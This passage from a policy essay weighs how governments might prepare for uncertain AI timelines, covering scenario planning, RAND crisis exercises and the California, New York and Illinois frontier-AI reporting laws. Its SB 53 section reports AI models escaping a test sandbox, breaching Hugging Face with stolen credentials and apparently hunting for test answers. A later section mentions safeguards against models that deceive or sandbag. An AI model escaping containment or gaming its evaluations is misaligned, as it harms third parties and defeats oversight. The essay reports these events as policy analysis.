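One worry is that this approach relies on probabilities after all. Saying that one policy works in more futures than another requires counting the futures, and counting each one once treats them as equally likely. Suppose the city regards any cost below $50 million as acceptable. Doing nothing is then acceptable in one of its three futures. If the council splits "AI does not arrive" into "research stalls" and "governments ban it", doing nothing becomes acceptable in two of four, although nothing about the world has changed. For the same reason, the water agency shouldn't read 25 failures in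 200 as a 12.5% chance of failure.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible defence of comparing policies across many sets of probabilities. If the evidence is too poor to support any precise probabilities, none of the sets has to be correct, so counting them doesn't mean assigning each a chance of being correct. They aren't sure how convincing this is. It also doesn't help people who compare policies across many futures, since exactly one of those futures will happen.

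They also object to using regret to decide what counts as acceptable, because adding an option that nobody wants can then change the choice. Suppose the city is considering only the two futures in which the pilot did best, and an insurer offers it a policy for $70 million. If AI arrives, the insurer refunds the premium and covers the whole loss. The city won't buy the policy, since it might regret wasting $70 million. But with the policy available, the city could have got through AI's arrival at no cost, so the pilot's largest regret rises from $5 million to $45 million. The full programme is now the better choice, because its largest regret is $40 million.

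Mogensen and Thorstad would instead fix the standard in advance, as with the $50 million limit. An insurer's offer doesn't affect whether the pilot costs less than that. They think a fixed standard particularly suits catastrophes, because a disaster that kills everyone is no less of a disaster if nobody could have prevented it. The method's developers defend using regret by saying that officials want choices that won't look foolish afterwards. That wish is understandable, but it seems a weak reason to let an unwanted insurance policy determine how a city prepares.

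The two philosophers reach no firm verdict. They find a fixed standard better than choosing the policy that ranks first on the most estimates, but other rules that use no standard of acceptability may be better than both.

### Which preparations make sense on any timeline

In their April 2026 review of AI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues also advise governments to look for measures that are useful in many futures. They sort policies by how much each depends on when transformative AI arrives.

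| Policy | When to act | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, tracking of AI progress, international forums | Now | Useful whether AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a quite different technology |
| Security and safety measures | When an AI system first shows a dangerous ability | A system that can help design a pathogen is a danger before it goes on sale |
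| Research, infrastructure and training | Continuously | Stopping and restarting with each new forecast is expensive |
| Help for workers who lose their jobs | When the effects appear, with the systems built beforehand | New benefits and retraining take years to set up |

Sarma and colleagues partly accept the common argument that governments should plan for transformative AI to arrive early because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. They say security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. But they warn that the argument can justify almost any amount of precaution if taken far enough. Hasty rules might favour large companies over small ones or stop useful research, and these harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions never pursued.

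Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the institutions they recommend won't be ready if AI matches human abilities between 2026 and 2029, as some heads of AI companies expect. Most of their research proposals, such as having independent teams check the leading forecasting models, would no longer matter, and yearly assessments of AI progress would be too slow. Help for workers could also come too late, since unemployment insurance, retraining and benefits that people keep between jobs all need years of legislation and administration. Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should start immediately and prioritize what they can finish quickly.

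Deciding what counts as a warning is also difficult. The review counts heavy automation of AI research as a reason to reassess, along with AI systems that can complete weeks-long software projects without help. But it advises against rules that trigger a response automatically, because it is hard to know in advance what crossing a threshold will mean. AI has already crossed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, such as passing professional exams, and none of them changed policy dramatically on its own.

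At a credence of 30%, the city's pilot was worth funding only if the chance of a useful warning was above 28%. Suppose there is a 60% chance that good evidence arrives in time, but only a 40% chance that the council then acts on it. The chance of a useful warning is then 24%, which is too low to justify the pilot. Agreeing beforehand who will decide, and how soon, could therefore be worth as much as better monitoring.

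### Rehearsing the decision

RAND also puts officials in simulated crises to find out how they would respond. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, players spend two hours advising the American president after a sudden development in artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the first year or so, which took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND has since run hundreds.

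*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which players learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had already built AGI and asked for government support. Players had to judge whether either claim was true, and wanted the government to be able to find out quickly.

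Players who most feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's, while those who were more afraid of the technology itself were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage favoured aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

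Players identified different gaps in other scenarios. In one about biological weapons, they wanted better disease surveillance and early warning, and closer monitoring of who had dangerous AI systems (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*). *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption, played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly all of them, players warned that AI could put whole categories of workers out of a job faster than existing safety nets could cope.

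Such warnings are weak evidence of how likely mass unemployment is, because the scenario had already presented the players with an economic crisis. The exercises are better evidence of what officials would lack in such a crisis. A government that can't check a company's claim to have built AGI would have a serious problem whether the claim was true or false, so even people who think AGI is far away have reason to want governments to be able to check.

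### Britain's five scenarios

Some governments now use AI scenarios in their planning. In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, helped run a one-day workshop for about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026) that the workshop's main conclusion was that governments must prepare for the full range of possibilities, including AGI or something far more capable within five years. They add that it could take as little as one to two years.

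Britain's Government Office for Science wrote a set of AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025. More than 70 experts chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would be and how far countries would cooperate, and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the combinations that made no sense, then voted for the five of the remaining 13 that seemed most varied and informative. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set and treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

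| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Little growth, job losses in a few sectors, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Modest growth, considerable job losses, many harms not contained |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most mental tasks | An economic boom, many new kinds of job |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Widespread job losses, profits mostly going abroad |
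| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks | Fast growth, widespread job losses, severe risks from AI that people can't control |

The office deliberately gives no probabilities. Departments are supposed to ask what each future would mean for their work and whether their policies would still work in it. This avoids an argument about timelines, but it doesn't tell a department how much to spend on a policy that only helps in Take-Off. An official who reports that a policy works in four scenarios out of five has, in effect, given the fifth a weight of 20%. That count would be badly misleading if the policy fails disastrously in Take-Off.

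The office says that people across government have widely used the earlier scenarios to test policies, but it doesn't identify a decision that changed as a result.

The best candidates are the measures Britain announced on 12 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government will extend two pilots in which AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in its computer systems. It will also consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and whether a bill on cyber security should cover AI systems that escape human oversight. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a statement to Parliament the same day, Narayan promised a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

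These measures fit the scenarios well. Repairing government computers is worthwhile even in Slow Burn, and the government could expand a small incident team if the world began to look like Take-Off. But the minister's stated reasons were the growing independence of AI agents and harms already happening, such as fraud using fake videos. Ministers might easily have taken the same measures without any scenarios. A department could provide better evidence of the scenarios' influence by publishing versions of a policy from before and after it was tested against all five futures, as RAND did with the water plan.

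## State laws that require information now and leave stronger measures for later

Since September 2025, California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the authorities. None of these laws sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. An early California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "light-touch" for this reason.

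### What the laws require

All three laws cover "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, companies that have trained such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

The laws mainly address catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California law, defines this as the risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

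A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company tests for them and what it does if it finds them. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. California and Illinois protect staff who report dangers.

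The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties. The New York terms below come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The Illinois terms come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
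| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
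| First public summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

In all three states, a company that discovers an immediate danger to life must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Smaller companies with frontier models must report incidents too, but only large developers face penalties for failing to report.

Even those penalties are small. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety promises would probably cost it more than the fine.

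The version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025 also prohibited companies from deploying some frontier models, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law*. The amended law contains no such ban.

### How an incident report could change a vote

Suppose Lena, a state senator, is considering a law that would require independent experts to test every powerful model before its release. The law would cost the economy $10 billion. It would prevent $30 billion of damage if transformative AI is coming soon, and none otherwise. Lena should support the law if she thinks the chance that transformative AI is coming soon is above one third, so at 30% she should vote against it.

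Now suppose that companies have to report serious incidents. If transformative AI is coming soon, there is a 60% chance of an incident in the next year. If it isn't, there is a 15% chance. After an incident, Lena's credence should rise to:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.15) ≈ 63%

If a year passes without one, her credence should fall to 17%. The table gives the results for senators who start with other credences.

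| Credence now | After an incident | After a year without one | Best vote on the testing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 5% | Against in both cases |
| 30% | 63% | 17% | For it only after an incident |
| 50% | 80% | 32% | For it only after an incident |
| 70% | 90% | 52% | For it in both cases |

The reports can change a senator's vote only if the senator's credence is between about 11% and 52%. At 30%, they are worth about $2.6 billion on average, because they let Lena support the testing law when it is probably needed and oppose it when it probably isn't. Reporting would cost $100 million a year if ten companies each spent $10 million.

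The laws also create staff and powers that a later law could use. New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that large developers will pay for and that can add reporting requirements without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions. RAND's list of measures that are useful on any timeline also included technical expertise in government. PulseAugur's *AI regulation should preserve future options, researchers say* describes a similar proposal, under which governments may have to spend a lot at first with no certainty of a return.

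### What SB 53 has produced since January 2026

The public still knows very little about what companies have told California, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. SB 53 is only partly responsible for the published frameworks, since the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily, according to the law's own text. The main change is that a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework.

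The law's weakness became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally prevent them from doing so. The models were in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service for fetching software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes they were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

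KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state, because the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes this kind of safety test. But the law's text also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to produce it. OpenAI's test was designed to produce hacking, but presumably not an escape, so lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion applied. A company deciding whether to report within 15 days needs a clearer rule.

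A later California State Assembly analysis records that legislators had themselves narrowed the definition by limiting some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the risk assessments for internal models confidential.

Narrowing the definition makes the reports less useful to someone like Lena. Suppose that counting only harmful incidents reduces the chance of a report from 60% to 20% if transformative AI is coming soon, and from 15% to 2% if it isn't. Each report would be stronger evidence that it is coming soon, but Lena would see far fewer reports, and their average value to her would fall from about $2.6 billion to $1.1 billion. New York and Illinois will require faster reports but define incidents in almost the same words, so companies might not have to report a similar breach there either, though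 New York's office could use its powers to ask for reports of near misses.

### Measures that nobody would regret

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the appeal of modest measures in *Import AI 405* (2025). Clark expected powerful AI soon but worried about recommending policies that would make sense only if that was right. Until then, he had supported what he called "no regret" actions, which would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

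- independent organisations that measure and test AI models
- better government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy
- investment in chip factories and electricity generation
- stronger security at AI companies

Clark contrasted these with actions that people would probably regret if powerful AI took longer. Extreme security at AI companies would make staff miserable and slow their work. Compulsory testing by outsiders before each release would be costly and might provoke a backlash, as a stricter California bill, SB 1047, had done in 2024. Dramatic demonstrations of how people could misuse AI might persuade politicians to act, but they might also give criminals ideas. If the danger then didn't appear, politicians would be harder to persuade next time.

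Governments could come to regret some measures on the first list. Ohio's electricity customers could pay for decades for power lines that data centres turn out not to need, and an unused chip factory would be a waste too. Clark's employer would also benefit from more chips and electricity. Independent testing and economic monitoring are much better examples of no-regret measures, because they are cheap and a government would want them for ordinary technologies as well.

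Clark's larger worry was that the actions on the first list would "almost certainly not" be sufficient if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. The phrase "no regret" covers only the case where AI develops slowly. If it develops quickly, a government that did nothing else may regret it enormously. A legislator who sees a 30% chance of fast AI but supports only the first list is, in practice, planning only for the 70% chance that AI is slow.

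### What two opposing camps agree on

In November 2025, people who disagree strongly about AI published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points of agreement. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, think AI will more likely than not transform the world within a decade. The statement uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

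| Subject | What both camps think | Where they still differ |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology that spreads gradually | – |
| Strong AGI within ten years | It would not be normal at all | Whether it is likely |
| Existing tests of AI | AI will soon match or beat experts on most of them | How much this shows about real jobs |
| Everyday tasks, such as booking a flight | AI may still be unreliable at them in 2029 | Whether this lasts five to ten years or much longer |
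| Overall importance | At least as great as the internet's | Whether something far bigger follows quickly |
| Making AI share people's aims (alignment) | Nobody has solved it, and it should not be the only defence | Whether other defences would work against superhuman AI |
| Critical systems, such as nuclear weapons | Today's AI must not control them | Whether better AI might one day earn more responsibility |
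| Openness | Companies should disclose safety measures, accept independent audits and protect whistleblowers | – |
| Government | It needs experts who can follow and test AI | – |
| Use of AI across the economy | Generally good | – |
| Rapid AI progress in secret | Dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Whether AI that automates AI research would cause an explosion of progress |

Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction already looks wrong, because AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems in 2026. But the policies in the statement don't depend on it, and a legislator who was wrong about it would have just as much reason to want audits.

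The agreement doesn't extend to dangers that nobody has observed yet. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects giving some risks low priority because they are "speculative", or putting off preparation because a risk isn't immediate enough. It also denies that controlling AI systems would be enough without aligning them. Someone who accepts these arguments will want to spend heavily before there is any incident to report, so Lena can use the joint statement to support the three state laws but not to decide how to vote on compulsory testing.

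Zvi Mowshowitz makes nearly the same distinction. In *The Three AI Pills* (August 2026), he argued that almost every measure then under serious discussion had small downsides and was worth taking even for people who expect AI to improve a lot but never become superintelligent. His examples include much more spending on alignment, transparency, audits, government expertise, tests of companies' internal models and enforcement of export controls. He treated a full international pause in frontier AI development differently, because it has serious downsides and makes sense only to people who expect superintelligence and think it would be very dangerous.

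Mowshowitz's list probably includes both cheap and expensive measures, since export controls, for example, reduce chipmakers' sales. Someone who gives superintelligence a 30% chance might reasonably think a pause would sacrifice too much today but want one if the evidence became much stronger. Mowshowitz allows for this by including preparations for slowing development among the measures that he considers already justified.

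### Agreeing on the stronger measure in advance

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular measure if particular evidence appears. For example, a state could decide now to require independent testing once two outside laboratories find that a model can carry out a major cyberattack on its own. If AI progress stalls, the rule never takes effect and imposes very little burden.

People who disagree about timelines may be able to agree on such a rule. On the earlier figures, a senator with a credence of 10% would oppose compulsory testing even after an incident, because 15% of the futures without transformative AI also contain an incident. If legislators could find a trigger that went off in only 2% of those futures, but still in 60% of the futures with transformative AI, the same senator's credence would rise from 10% to 77% once it went off. Anyone who started above about 2% would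 then want testing. But it is hard to find evidence that is this reliable and still arrives early.

SB 53 turns companies' own if-then commitments into legal duties. A large developer chooses its thresholds and what it will do when a model crosses one, and must then do it. OpenAI's framework includes a "high" level of cybersecurity risk, and in February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog then accused OpenAI of violating the law, which OpenAI disputes.

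After OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards against models that deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. The company admitted that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability, and had relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its staff. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of long independent tasks.

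California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI did test the model and announce that it had crossed the threshold. But that didn't settle whether the safeguards were required, because OpenAI had also written the rule and decided what it meant. The Hugging Face breach five months later involved newer models, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards. It does give people less reason to trust a company's own assurance that a model lacks independence.

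### Would the warning come in time?

Reporting laws could be too slow. Suppose a serious incident happens in California in February 2027. The company tells the state within 15 days, but the public summary that includes it may not appear until January 2028. SB 53 took effect almost a year after legislators introduced it in January 2025. If they introduced a new law when the summary appeared and it moved at the same speed, it would take effect in about January 2029, nearly two years after the incident. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027.

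The process could go faster. California's officials can pass incident reports to the legislature and governor without waiting for the yearly summary. Illinois legislators can also act quickly. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first amendment to SB 315 on 11 May 2026, and both houses had passed the bill by 29 May, 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. But the audits it requires do not start until 19 months later.

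Delay matters less if stronger rules still provide most of their benefit when they arrive late. After an incident, Lena's credence is 63%, so a testing law that costs $10 billion is worth passing if it can still prevent a little over half of the $30 billion of damage. If it can't, she learns of the danger from her reports too late to do much about it. The city's pilot likewise needed more than a 28% chance of a useful warning. An if-then rule already in law would avoid the year of legislating, though officials would still need staff and tests ready to use.

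### Who can move the trigger?

A company that approaches its own threshold has a reason to raise it. The latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they came close to certain red lines, according to KQED. A company covered by SB 53 can still weaken or abandon such a promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

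The law may encourage weak promises, because a company can be fined for breaking a strict framework but not for writing a lenient one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the legal minimum to Nolan as choosing a voluntary plan, being honest about it and changing it as needed. Illinois's auditors must be independent of the company and will see its unredacted documents, but they will mainly check whether it followed its own plan, so a company with a poor plan could still pass.

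Letting thresholds change makes sense because tests become outdated, and crossing a threshold may not mean what people expected, as Sarma and colleagues warned. As a compromise, the law could require companies to publish a weaker threshold some months before it takes effect and to keep the old one for any model they have already started testing. Legislators could also write a few thresholds into the law.

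### The cost if the danger never comes

The remaining objection is that early rules burden companies for nothing if AI stalls. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns of an emerging patchwork of state laws. So far, however, the three laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, which also reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard. A company can write one framework for all three states and use the 72-hour deadline everywhere. The laws also let states accept equivalent federal rules for reporting incidents, so companies might not have to report under two systems if Congress acted.

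The revenue threshold protects small companies from most of the cost. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and less than 0.01% for Anthropic. The burden would therefore be heaviest for companies that had just crossed the threshold, which might be the ones trying to compete with today's leaders. Legislators could reduce that burden by phasing in the more expensive duties, such as audits, as a company grows.

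A less obvious risk is that these laws create misplaced confidence. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security". SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only very large models. If a cheaper model caused the first disaster, the state might have spent the previous several years receiving reassuring reports about other companies.
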